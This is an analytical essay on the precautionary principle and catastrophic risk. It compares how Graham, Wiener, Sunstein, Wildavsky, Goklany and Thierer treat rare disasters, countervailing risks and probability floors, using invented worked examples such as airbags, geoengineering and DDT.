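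Airbags are a simple example. In *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation*, a speech to risk analysts, Graham (2002) admitted he had once predicted that front-seat airbags would save 9,000 American lives a year. By then, the figure looked closer to 3,000. Airbags also inflate hard enough to kill a small child. They might, for instance, save 3,000 people a year but kill 100 children. If parents moved their children to the back seat, the airbags might kill only 10, and another 50 children might survive ordinary frontal crashes.

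| Policy | Lives saved in crashes | Deaths from airbags | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No airbags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airbags | 3,000 | 100 | 2,900 |
| Airbags, with children in the back | 3,050 | 10 | 3,040 |

Moving children to the back seat is risk-superior because it reduces deaths from both crashes and airbags. But airbags would be worth having even if children stayed in the front, so a countervailing risk isn't in itself a reason to reject a precaution.

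Graham's forecast was wrong by 6,000 lives a year, sixty times the number of children in the example. Listing more countervailing risks wouldn't have corrected that. The totals also don't show who dies. Some of the children would have survived a minor crash in a car without an airbag, and their parents could reasonably object that the policy killed their children to save other people. Graham says risk managers should consider fairness, but a count of net lives gives it no weight.

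Which danger people treat as the target often depends on which one they consider first. Graham mentions California's limits on soot and nitrogen dioxide, which were so strict that carmakers might have had to stop selling diesel cars there. European governments encouraged diesel, which uses less fuel and so looks like a precaution against climate change. Each policy reduced one danger but worsened the other. Officials who listed both dangers should reach the same answer whichever one they noticed first.

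A complete cost-benefit analysis would include the risks that a precaution creates, since any deaths it causes are among its costs. Risk-risk analysis therefore mainly corrects an omission, as does the mildest form of Sunstein's catastrophe principle. But Wiener (2005), in a *Book Reviews* essay on Posner's *Catastrophe*, complains that Posner treats risk-risk analysis as only a partial cost-benefit analysis. Wiener wants analysts to examine the whole "portfolio" of risks that a measure affects. For instance, Posner's tax on greenhouse gases might encourage a switch to nuclear fusion, which might itself carry a very small risk of catastrophe.

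### Why people neglect rare catastrophes

In the familiar "tragedy of the commons," people use up a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Wiener thinks societies can often solve this problem because the damage builds up gradually and people notice it. Prices rise as a resource becomes scarce, neighbors watch one another, and governments pass laws. His examples of success are the American Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals.

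He calls the opposite problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". A rare catastrophe may arrive with no earlier signs and leave no time to respond. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, identifies three causes of neglect in particular:

- The unavailability heuristic: people judge a danger by the examples they can remember, and they can't remember a disaster that has never happened.
- Mass numbing: people's concern doesn't keep pace with the number of possible victims.
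- Underdeterrence: the threat of legal liability does too little to restrain those who create the danger. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to sue it in.

Unlike Sunstein's argument about political delay, these causes don't depend on the disaster being far in the future, so they could also explain why people neglect the risk from an engineered germ that could escape next week.

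Some evidence points the other way, and Wiener raised part of it against Posner in 2005. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other researchers had found that people sometimes neglect routine dangers and exaggerate rare, dreaded ones, a point Parson also made. In a later article, Wiener suggests that the findings can be reconciled. The public tends to worry more than experts do about vivid dangers that people have experienced, such as plane crashes, which are rare for any one passenger but familiar from the news. Experts tend to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes outside anyone's experience.

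This distinction seems plausible, but it requires checking in each case whether people neglect the danger. A catastrophe that nobody has experienced can still frighten people if films and newspapers make it vivid. If the public already exaggerates a danger, neglect is no longer a reason for officials to push for more precaution.

### What precaution Wiener supports

In the 2005 review, Wiener says that officials should multiply the low probability of a catastrophe by its impact, add a premium for risk aversion, and see whether the result justifies the cost of prevention. This is close to the second form of Sunstein's principle, and like Sunstein, Wiener doesn't say how large the premium should be.

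Wiener would also start from a larger loss than Posner does. He suggests that the average value of a life worldwide might be around $1.5 million, thirty times the $50,000 that Posner uses for extinction. At that rate, the deaths of six billion people would cost $9 quadrillion. With Posner's 1 in 10 million annual chance of a collider disaster, the expected loss would be $900 million a year, more than three times what Posner guessed the research was worth. Wiener adds that even this calculation leaves something out, because losing all of humanity differs in kind from losing many individual people.

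But he doesn't want analysts to treat the loss as infinite. If they did, any chance of extinction, however small, would carry an infinite expected loss, and they couldn't rank one danger above another. People can also imagine more ways for the world to end as they consider lower probabilities. Wiener thinks this makes setting priorities nearly impossible, though he warns that keeping only the "plausible" dangers could bring back the neglect that Posner wants to correct.

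In his 2016 article, Wiener argues that the best reason to act in advance is that people can't learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. Sunstein's strongest form of precaution, by contrast, depends on unknown probabilities.

| | People could learn from the first disaster | Nobody would be left to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability roughly known** | A flood in a coastal city | An asteroid that kills everyone |
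| **Probability unknown** | A new industrial chemical | An accelerator accident that destroys the Earth |

Sunstein's strongest form applies to the bottom row if the chemical could cause a catastrophe. Wiener's case for precaution is best in the right-hand column, so he has a strong reason to prepare for the asteroid even though astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike. He has less reason to restrict the chemical if people would notice the first injuries in time to stop using it.

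I find Wiener's distinction more useful than Sunstein's for deciding when to act early, because nearly everything new is uncertain at first and most of it wouldn't kill everyone. Officials would still need some judgment to apply it. Survivors could learn from a pandemic that came once in two centuries, but their descendants might have forgotten the lesson by the next one. People can also learn about some disasters without suffering them. Wiener notes that scientists can study past asteroid collisions and climate shifts, but an accident that has never happened leaves them no past cases to study.

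He attaches conditions to this. Officials need careful analysis to avoid spending on the wrong dangers, and they need to check whether a precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. He also wants them to look for measures that reduce several risks together.

### What Graham accepts and what he requires

Graham comes closer to accepting the precautionary principle than his later speeches might suggest. In *Decision-analytic refinements of the precautionary principle*, Graham (2001) says that the principle has a sound basis in decision theory, particularly when the hazard is serious and the cost of protection is tolerable. He then proposes refinements for cases where the exposure may have benefits as well as dangers, the protective action may create hazards, or a delay for targeted research may lead to a wiser decision.

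That year he became head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In that job he repeatedly named tobacco, lead and asbestos as cases in which governments had taken too little precaution. He said that acting on early signs of danger could have prevented much of the harm, so he doesn't insist on proof before a government acts.

He does want a scientific evaluation of the hazard first. In 2002 he said that officials should also formally analyze the benefits, risks and costs of the alternatives "where feasible". Graham (2003), in *The Perils of the Precautionary Principle*, approved of a similar requirement in the European Commission's guidance but left out those two words. The omission matters for catastrophes because "where feasible" lets officials act even when nobody knows the probability. Without that exception, they might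 have to wait for an analysis that nobody can produce.

Graham also warns against counting caution twice. Analysts often build safety factors into their estimates, so officials should find out how cautious an estimate already is before adding more. Suppose the best estimate of a danger is a one in a million chance of 10 million deaths, or 10 expected deaths. A cautious analyst reports an upper bound of one in 100,000, which gives 100 expected deaths. If an official then doubles this as a catastrophe premium, the government will spend as if 200 people were going to die.

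Graham's possible precautions range from research and warning labels to bans. In *Risk Management in a Complex World* (2004), he says that more research may be the most promising precaution for many hazards that scientists have only begun to study, and that an interim legal restriction combined with research is sometimes appropriate. He wants officials to review their measures as the science develops, and outside bodies to check their work. In the United States, those checks came from his own office, the courts and Congress.

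Graham's speeches of December 2002, October 2003, September 2004 and October 2004 contain no separate rule for catastrophe or irreversible harm. In *Risk and Precaution*, Graham (2004) explains that he saw no need for a new universal principle because existing theories of option value and the value of information already cover sensible precautions.

He is also skeptical of predicted disasters. He recalls scholars in the 1970s who forecast a global catastrophe as population outgrew resources, and a $50 million research program that found no consistent support for a link between power lines and cancer. He warns that extreme precaution diverts regulators from known hazards to speculative ones. But past false alarms don't show that a government should ignore the next one. If it spends $1 billion on each of 100 alarms and only one is real, the $100 billion total is still far less than the loss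 it avoids by preventing a $1 trillion disaster. Jared Diamond, whose book *Collapse* Wiener reviewed alongside Posner's, argued similarly for tolerating some false alarms.

In his best-known argument for innovation, Graham imagines a government in 1850 that approves no technology until its inventor proves it safe, and asks what would have happened to electricity, plastics and medicines. He says innovation works through trial, error and refinement. He doesn't mention that this argument doesn't apply to the cases in the right-hand column of the table, where the first serious error would leave no chance to try again.

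### What his method allows against catastrophe

Graham's approach can still lead to very strict precautions. *Risk-based decision analysis in support of precautionary policies* describes a model in which a decision-maker starts with a subjective probability that an activity is unsafe. Depending on that probability, the best choice is to go ahead, do research and follow the result, or avoid the activity without further study.

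To see what catastrophe does to these thresholds, take an invented activity that brings $10 billion of benefits. If it is unsafe, it also causes a loss, L. Research costs $1 billion and causes no delay. If p is the probability that the activity is unsafe, the choices have these expected values, in billions of dollars:

- Go ahead: 10 − pL.
- Avoid it: 0.
- Do research that is always right: 10(1 − p) − 1.

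If the research misses a tenth of real dangers, its value changes by 0.1p(10 − L), because the activity sometimes goes ahead when it shouldn't. The table shows the threshold probabilities at which the best choice changes. Research is best between the two thresholds.

| Loss if unsafe | Quality of the research | Go ahead below | Avoid above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Always right | 1.1% | 90% |
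| $100 billion | Misses a tenth of real dangers | 1.2% | 47% |
| $10 trillion | Always right | 0.01% | 90% |
| $10 trillion | Misses a tenth of real dangers | 0.01% | 0.9% |

With the larger loss, the decision-maker should stop and investigate at a probability of about one in 10,000. This result doesn't require a special rule for catastrophe. But whether to ban the activity depends heavily on how accurate the research is. If the research is always right, even a very dangerous activity is worth studying. If it misses a tenth of real dangers, a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss is enough to justify avoiding the activity altogether.

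So Graham's preference for research is weaker when the harm is catastrophic and the tests are unreliable. The model also requires a probability, which can be subjective, though Sunstein would object that a subjective probability may have no evidence behind it. In those four speeches, Graham recommends decision analysis for problems with high scientific uncertainty but gives no rule for cases where officials refuse to name any probability.

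### Catastrophe on both sides of a decision

Wiener gives several examples of precautions that might cause disasters themselves. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A war to disarm terrorists might create chaos in which someone steals biological weapons. The economists Rheinberger and Treich mention geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a remedy that could also be catastrophic. Wiener thinks it would be "ironic and mistaken" to ignore such dangers when the original complaint was that people neglect improbable disasters.

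Suppose abrupt warming has a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people over the next ten years. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would reduce that chance to 0.02% but would have a 0.05% chance of causing a different disaster that also killed a billion. Cutting emissions would reduce the original chance only to 0.05% but wouldn't risk causing another disaster. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out financial costs.

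| Option | Expected deaths from warming | Expected deaths from the remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Reflect sunlight | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Cut emissions | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

Reflecting sunlight is the best protection against warming, but cutting emissions is the better policy. If officials couldn't cut emissions, reflecting sunlight would still be better than doing nothing, because it removes 0.08 percentage points of disaster probability and adds 0.05. Both disasters would kill the same number of people, so officials would only have to judge whether reflecting sunlight removed more probability of disaster than it added.

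Wiener's premium for risk aversion doesn't change this ranking if officials apply it equally to both disasters, but it can do harm if they apply it only to the target risk. Suppose the remedy had a 0.1% chance of causing disaster. On average, the remedy would then save 800,000 people and kill a million. An official who doubled only the deaths from warming would count 1.6 million saved and approve a remedy expected to kill more people than it saves.

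Sunstein's first qualification to his 2006 principle addresses the same problem by requiring officials to consider the catastrophic risks that a precaution may itself carry. When they know the probabilities, this leads to the same comparison as Wiener's. When they don't, Sunstein turns to maximin, which doesn't help here because a billion people die in the worst case whether officials reflect sunlight or do nothing. Wiener's emphasis on learning might help them choose. If officials could test the reflection on a small scale and stop at the first sign of trouble, they would have a reason to prefer it to a danger they couldn't test in the same way.

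Graham's second refinement also covers this case. In 2004 he asked whether the precautionary principle should also apply to the risks of precautionary measures. He would probably want research on both dangers before a decision, but research takes time. If the only choices were to reflect sunlight or do nothing, and the dangers were spread evenly over the decade, waiting five years would lose about 150,000 of the 300,000 lives that reflecting sunlight saves on average. The research would have to do more good than that to justify the delay.

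His requirement of prior analysis also becomes awkward when the remedy is a new technology. If reflecting sunlight is seen as a precaution against warming, the analysis must come before anyone uses it, but if it is seen as an innovation, the analysis must come before anyone bans it. Officials can avoid this problem only by applying the same standard of evidence to using the technology and to banning it.

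The same is true when people list countervailing risks. Wiener suggests that an asteroid mission might bring back an alien germ. People could invent a danger like that to block a precaution, just as they could to block a technology. If the mere possibility of a countervailing catastrophe were enough to stop a precaution, the paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong principle would return. Wiener avoids this by weighing the dangers instead of counting them, which requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

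A risk-superior move is the only part of the method that can work without probabilities. If a measure reduces one danger and doesn't increase any other, it makes people safer however likely the dangers are, and officials only have to decide whether they can afford it. This is why, in the example, cutting emissions is safer than doing nothing. Without probabilities, officials can't show that it is also safer than reflecting sunlight, because it leaves more of the danger from warming in place.

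## The narrow exceptions of Wildavsky, Goklany and Thierer

One of Graham's arguments against the strong precautionary principle is that innovation works through trial, error and refinement. This is the main argument for Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Thierer. If people learn to make things safe by using them, a rule that forbids their use until someone proves them safe also prevents the learning. Indur Goklany puts more weight on the dangers that a ban leaves in place. All three accept some precaution against very large harms, but they leave less room for it than Sunstein, Posner or Wiener do.

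### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compares two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing a danger before it does damage. He calls it "a mode of control by a central mind", and one of his examples is a ban on certain drugs. Resilience means coping with a danger after it appears and recovering from it. His example is a drug industry inventive enough to produce new medicines for new diseases.

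He accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thinks resilience usually works better. Anticipation makes most sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

Suppose, for example, that ten new diseases are equally likely to cause the next epidemic, and each would kill a million people. A government can afford either a perfect vaccine against one of them or better hospitals and laboratories, which would prevent 30% of the deaths from any of them. The vaccine has a one in ten chance of being the right one, so it would save 100,000 people on average, while the hospitals and laboratories would save 300,000. The vaccine is the better choice only if scientists can identify the coming disease with a probability above 30%.

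But if each disease would spread too fast for the hospitals and laboratories to save anyone, resilience achieves nothing, and the vaccine is better even with a one-in-ten chance of helping.

Wildavsky came close to stating this as an exception ten years before the book. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagine conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Then, they write, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They don't specify a number of deaths or require the danger to be likely or close. However, the passage partly describes how people think once they lose confidence in their institutions, so it doesn't show that Wildavsky and Weiner thought such conditions were common.

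### Goodin's objection

The political philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, argued that trial and error is suitable only if errors are likely to be small and people can quickly recognize and correct them. A single reactor accident might do more harm than the lesson is worth. Radiation might also cause cancers that appear only decades later, after engineers have built many more reactors of the same kind.

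Wildavsky in effect answers this with his case against what he calls "trial without error". Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, quotes his argument that people who must know in advance how everything will turn out "cannot do anything at all". Wildavsky adds that if new things become more costly to try, people will try fewer of them and miss chances to reduce existing hazards. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* draws from his work the minimum test that safety rules must save more people than they kill.

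This is a good argument against demanding proof of safety for every new technology, and Goodin could accept all of it for toasters and most medicines. But like Graham's version, it applies much less to the few technologies whose first serious error might leave no chance to recover.

Wildavsky had defended his view in a letter to *American Scientist*, dated four days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", and took it as a sign that risk is part of life. The accident did teach engineers a great deal. But they could learn from it because little radiation escaped, and Goodin thought nobody could count on that condition.

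A better reply to Goodin is that people can often keep the first trial small. If a drug kills 1% of its users, a trial with 200 patients would cause about two deaths, while selling it to a million people would cause 10,000. This works when the harm grows with the size of the trial, but not for a germ that spreads by itself, because one laboratory escape could cause the same pandemic as a hundred. For dangers of that kind, Wildavsky's own remark about difficulties from which people can't recover is a reason to choose anticipation.

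### Goklany's order of threats

Goklany doesn't discard the precautionary principle. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2001), he objects that people who use it to ban a technology overlook the calamities that the ban itself may create or prolong, and he applies it to both sides of the decision. To do this, Goklany ranks threats by their nature, magnitude, immediacy, uncertainty and persistence, and by how far people can alleviate them. His criteria compare threats that are otherwise alike:

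- Human health: threats to people generally come before threats to the environment, and deaths come before illness.
- Immediacy: threats that are close in time come before later ones.
- Uncertainty: more likely threats come before less likely ones.
- Expected value: threats with a larger expected harm come first.
- Adaptation: a threat counts for less if people have ways to cope with it.
- Irreversibility: permanent or long-lasting harms come before temporary ones.

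Suppose a poor country is deciding whether to ban DDT, which kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria but also thins the eggshells of some birds. If the country bans it and has no affordable substitute, more people will die of malaria. These deaths are nearly certain, will start within months, and are irreversible. The bird population may shrink, but it can recover once the spraying stops. The malaria deaths outweigh the harm to birds on every criterion, so the country should keep using DDT, at least on the walls of houses. In a country without malaria, a ban wouldn't cause those deaths, and the same criteria could support it.

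The order of priority is much less clear when one of the threats is a remote catastrophe. Suppose a disease will almost certainly kill 100,000 people next year, and a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 500 million people in about fifty years and leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. The government can afford to deal with only one.

| Criterion | Which threat comes first | Reason |
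|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | The disease | Next year instead of fifty years away |
| Uncertainty | The disease | Almost certain instead of 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected value | The technology | 500,000 expected deaths instead of 100,000 |
| Irreversibility | The technology | Society would not recover |
| Adaptation | Unclear | People might find a remedy within fifty years |

Each criterion applies only when everything else is equal, so the list alone can't settle this case. If the government goes by expected deaths, it should deal with the technology unless people have more than an 80% chance of finding a complete remedy in time.

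Officials who simply counted criteria would also count some facts twice. The expected value of 500,000 deaths already includes the low probability, so it would be a mistake to mark the technology down again for uncertainty. Similarly, people may learn to cope with later threats, which is one good reason to give those threats less weight, but the adaptation criterion already covers it.

Goklany therefore doesn't need a separate exception for catastrophe. A catastrophe's size and permanence raise its priority, but a smaller threat can still come first if it is closer and more certain. Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution but isn't strictly required.

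### Thierer's adjectives

Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", a policy of allowing new technologies and business models by default. Under this policy, people who want to restrict a technology in advance have to justify the restriction, which reverses the burden of proof in the strong precautionary principle.

Thierer's first edition mentions an exception only briefly. He says that laws have sometimes restricted a technology in advance when the possible harm is "extreme in character" and poses "a direct threat to physical well-being". He calls such cases extremely rare, and he is describing American law more than proposing a test.

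Readers of the first edition of *Permissionless Innovation* mostly wanted to know when precaution does make sense, so Thierer added a section on it to the second edition (2016). He writes there that a threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require at least a light version of the precautionary principle. A table beside this passage adds a fifth condition, that the harm is "highly probable". Even then, he wants a cost-benefit analysis and a check on whether the precaution would create new dangers.

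He later reworded the test in a blog draft, Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022).

| Wording | Conditions | How he joins them | What he allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Extreme; a direct threat to physical well-being | "And" | Legal restrictions in advance |
| 2016, main statement | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | Commas only | At least a light version of the precautionary principle |
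| 2016, table | The same four, plus highly probable | A list | Precaution "might make sense" |
| 2016, later passage | Immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | "Or" | Concern by policymakers |
| 2022 | The five from 2016, plus directly threatening to "life and limb" | "Or" | The most extreme precautionary controls |

The main 2016 statement makes most sense if every condition must be met. Thierer says he wants to focus precaution on the worst cases "that meet those criteria". A journalist's paraphrase in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* also joins irreversible, immediate and catastrophic with "and".

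Thierer's 2022 wording is looser in two ways. Any one of the conditions now seems to be enough, and they apply only to the most extreme controls, so a milder precaution might be acceptable even if the harm met none of them. Thierer's examples support the looser reading. Besides autonomous weapons, he suggests that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already pass the test, although they are hardly a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense. But he can't mean the "or" between the conditions quite literally, because then a cream that was highly likely to cause a mild rash would qualify for the strictest controls. He probably treats the conditions as considerations that add up to a case for strict control, which leaves officials to decide how many are enough.

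R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* contains another paraphrase of his position, in which experimentation should go ahead unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". This keeps the requirement that the harm be tangible and immediate, but drops the requirement that it be catastrophic and irreversible. The wording isn't Thierer's, so it doesn't show that he has changed his test.

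His examples also suggest that he uses "catastrophic" loosely. In 2016 he mentions government restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas, and Reason's example is drones flying immediately above airport runways. A bazooka or a drone might kill the few hundred people on an airliner, far below Sunstein's threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths. Thierer's test thus requires less harm than Sunstein's but is much stricter in every other respect.

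He also allows some caution on other grounds. He thinks human cloning and genetic experimentation need a fuller examination because they raise questions about what it means to be human.

### How each condition narrows the exception

We can see what the strict reading of 2016 excludes by starting with everything that might kill hundreds of thousands of people or do comparable damage to a society, then applying Thierer's other conditions one at a time.

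| Condition | A possible catastrophe that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Irreversible | A flu pandemic that kills 500,000 people but from which the country recovers |
| Tangible, in the sense of physical | A surveillance system that permanently ends free elections |
| Immediate | A chemical that causes fatal cancers thirty years later |
| Highly probable | An accelerator accident that might destroy the Earth |

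The last condition leaves very little of the exception, because an ordinary cost-benefit test already justifies an enormous precaution when a catastrophe is highly probable. The same is true of the first of Sunstein's 2020 conditions.

Thierer also differs from the writers he cites in requiring a high probability. He takes the phrase "anti-catastrophe principle" from Sunstein, who designed it for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. Nobody can show that such a danger is highly probable, so no hazard can satisfy both tests. Thierer also quotes the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who gives the precautionary principle a limited role when irreversible damage is imminent "and/or" when scientists know too little about the causes to agree. Ignorance that may justify precaution for Majone is therefore a reason to let the technology go ahead under Thierer's strict test.

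Thierer is less strict elsewhere in the same section. He says the question is whether the possible downsides are "so potentially catastrophic that trial-and-error experimentation simply cannot be allowed to continue". This wording doesn't require the harm to be probable or immediate, and it comes close to accepting Goodin's objection. If this were his whole test, his exception would resemble Wiener's concern with disasters that would leave nobody to learn from them.

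### Catastrophes that give no warning

Thierer contrasts immediate harms with harms that are distant or have an "unclear timeline", so his exception excludes more than harms in the remote future. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend ten years altering a virus that would kill most of humanity within months if it escaped. In the first year, the harm is distant. By the tenth year, the virus could escape any day, but nobody can say when, so the timeline is unclear. Once people start dying, the harm is immediate, but stopping the research will no longer save them.

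An immediacy condition does little damage if people can see the harm coming and still have time to prevent it. Suppose officials treat a harm as immediate when it is two years away. If the precaution takes one year, they can safely wait, but if it takes five, they will start three years too late. The delay leads to three years of avoidable damage if the harm is reversible, but the precaution fails completely if the harm is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

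"Immediate" could also mean sudden. The condition would then cover the virus and exclude harms that build up slowly enough for people to notice and correct them. This reading would fit Thierer's argument for trial and error much better, but it doesn't fit his contrast with distant harms and unclear timelines.

Tangibility also has two meanings. In Thierer's table it means physical rather than psychic, so it excludes offense and anxiety but not a deadly virus. Elsewhere in the book, however, he says policymakers shouldn't restrict new technologies in advance without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". If a tangible harm has to be actual in this sense, the condition excludes every catastrophe that hasn't happened before, and the virus would qualify only after it had killed someone.

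### The reason for the conditions

Wildavsky and Thierer have a serious reason for wanting a narrow exception. Anyone with some imagination can describe a disaster that a new technology might cause. Wildavsky points out that "worst case" assumptions can turn ordinary conditions into disasters if the right combination of unlikely events occurs. If such a story were enough to justify a restriction, governments would restrict nearly everything.

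Thierer adds that people rarely notice what they lose because of a restriction. Until around 1990, the US government kept commercial business off the network that became the internet. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending commercial e-mail over it was illegal. Thierer thinks the officials meant well but couldn't imagine what they were preventing.

Thierer also gives many examples of fears that faded. When companies began using radio tags to track goods, some critics compared the tags to the biblical "mark of the beast", and legislators in several states introduced bills to regulate them. None passed, and the panic was largely over within a few years. In 2006, 410 members of the US House voted for a bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries because of a fear of online predators that he says was greatly exaggerated. In his 2022 draft he argues that precautionary rules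 miss harms nobody foresaw, so blocking every speculative danger still wouldn't make people safe.

These examples support his default of allowing new technologies, but they are weak evidence about catastrophe. If the critics of radio tags had been right, people would have lost some privacy and could have changed the law. A history of technologies that people adapted to also can't include one that killed everyone.

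Blocking exaggerated fears doesn't require an immediacy condition either. An exception limited to disasters from which society couldn't recover would already have excluded radio tags and social networks, since hardly anyone expected them to destroy civilization. Immediacy does have the advantage that if someone predicts a disaster within two years and nothing happens, others can see the prediction was wrong, while a prediction without a date can justify a restriction forever. But officials could also reject undated predictions that lack evidence of how the disaster would happen. The laboratory could provide that evidence for its virus before anyone died, even though nobody could say when the virus might escape.

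## How improbable a catastrophe can be before the exception lapses

Like Wildavsky and Thierer, any critic who makes an exception for catastrophe needs to keep invented disasters from stopping a new technology. Without a limit, the exception would let people demand unlimited spending against a disaster they had made up. The critic therefore needs a probability floor, a likelihood or plausibility below which officials may ignore a possible catastrophe, or another limit with the same effect.

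The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Martin Peterson's rule, which sets no minimum probability. Under it, officials would reject every option that has any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If that level is a catastrophe, they would probably have to reject every option, including doing nothing.

A probability floor matters most when a rule ignores how likely a threat is once the threat has cleared the floor. In *Uncertainty*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2012) suggests that officials who don't know the probabilities should weigh the worst case against the best. They choose a number, α, to express their pessimism, and value each option at α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case. Suppose a technology might bring $1 trillion or cause a $600 trillion catastrophe. An official would approve it only if α were below about 0.17%, so almost anyone who includes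 the catastrophe will reject the technology. Farber tells officials to use the worst case that is worth considering, so the decision here depends on whether they think the catastrophe is likely enough to include.

### Manson's objection

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that a precautionary rule defeats itself if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid something. Rendall (2017) retells Manson's main example in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Someone wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions because warming might devastate the planet. But the cuts might cause a worldwide depression, the depression might bring militarist governments to power, and those governments might start a nuclear war. The rule would therefore forbid both the emissions and the cuts.

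Limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophes answers Sunstein's paralysis objection but not Manson's, because anyone imaginative enough can describe a ban leading to an equally terrible outcome.

A good reply is that warming is much more likely than emission cuts to cause a catastrophe. But someone who says that the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough can't use this reply, because it relies on a judgment about likelihood.

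### Where to put the floor

To deal with this problem, Gardiner adds a fourth condition to the three he took from Rawls, which is that the threat must be realistic. The rest of his principle compares outcomes without using their probabilities, so only this condition excludes Manson's war. But "realistic" could mean a chance above one in a thousand or above one in a billion.

The philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. Officials might consider whether the hypothesis is coherent, whether it explains anything, and whether something similar has happened before. According to the encyclopedia, he distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. The strangelet disaster in Posner's collider example might qualify, since physicists could describe how it would happen while giving strong reasons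 to think it wouldn't. Resnik requires only "reasonable" measures, so a threat that passes his test doesn't automatically justify a ban.

Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* quotes a similar wording, which requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from the activity to a catastrophe. Much depends on the word "scientifically", because Manson's story about a war also includes a mechanism.

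Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, sets the floor by looking at the precaution as well as the threat. Officials choose the weakest standard of evidence under which the principle doesn't also forbid the precaution. In the climate example, they might try these standards in turn:

- The catastrophe is logically possible. This forbids both emissions and cuts.
- Someone can describe the steps leading to it. This still forbids both.
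- Scientists have good evidence for the main steps. This forbids high emissions but not the cuts, so officials stop here.

Steel's method is a direct reply to Manson, but it doesn't help when the evidence is equally good on both sides. If reflecting sunlight away from the Earth had a well-documented chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as warming, officials would still have to compare the probabilities.

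A fixed minimum probability can also make policy change abruptly. Suppose officials count a threat as realistic if its probability is above one in a million. If new research lowers an estimate from 1.1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, they go from strong precautions to none, although the danger has hardly changed.

Sunstein's 2006 floor avoids this because it rises with the cost of the precaution. He accepts a low probability for a cheap measure, but wants a higher, demonstrable one before a society halves its standard of living. An expected-value test produces much the same pattern without a floor. The table uses Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction and assumes that each measure would remove the danger completely.

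| Cost of the precaution | Probability at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| $600,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| $600 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $60 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $15 trillion, roughly half of a year's US output | 1 in 40 |

Under this test, no danger is too improbable to count, but the amount the government may spend on it becomes trivial as its probability falls. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion, the government may spend $600.

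The table leaves out Sunstein's requirement that the probability be "demonstrable". A cost-benefit analyst whose best guess was 3% would approve the $15 trillion precaution, but Sunstein would want evidence for the 3% first. The strongest form of his own principle applies when nobody can assign a probability, let alone demonstrate one, so under this requirement it could never justify halving the standard of living.

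### Whether a floor fits Knightian uncertainty

Sunstein points out a puzzle in Gardiner's requirement. Maximin is supposed to apply when people can't assign probabilities, but calling an outcome unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low. If officials know nothing about how likely a disaster is, they have no grounds for dismissing it as unrealistic.

A floor on probability is incompatible with pure Knightian uncertainty. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) represents deep uncertainty as a set of probability assignments, any of which might be right. One event counts as at least as likely as another only if it is at least as likely under every assignment in the set. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the extreme case, the set includes every possible assignment, and the chance of a disaster could be anything from zero to 100%. Officials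 therefore can't say whether the disaster's probability is above or below the floor.

Officials who call a threat realistic usually know a little more than this. They might think a disaster that would kill 100 million people has a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5. The expected toll is then between 1,000 and 20 million deaths, which is too wide a range to be much use in a budget. But even the lowest probability is above the one-in-a-million floor. This bounded uncertainty resolves Sunstein's puzzle. It also fits Gardiner's wording, which allows for extremely insecure probabilities as well as ones that nobody can know.

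The floor is harder to apply when the estimated probability is a range that includes it, such as one in a billion to one in a thousand. If officials use the top of the range, the threat qualifies for the exception. But Manson's war might then qualify too, since nobody can prove that the top of its range is below the floor. If officials use the bottom, they will exclude most new dangers, because it is very hard to show that the probability of something unprecedented is at least as high as the floor.

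Moving to bounded uncertainty also weakens Sunstein's answer to the charge of infinite risk aversion, because that answer works only when people don't know the odds. The more officials know about a threat's probability, the more confidently they can call the threat realistic, but the less excuse they have for then ignoring that probability.

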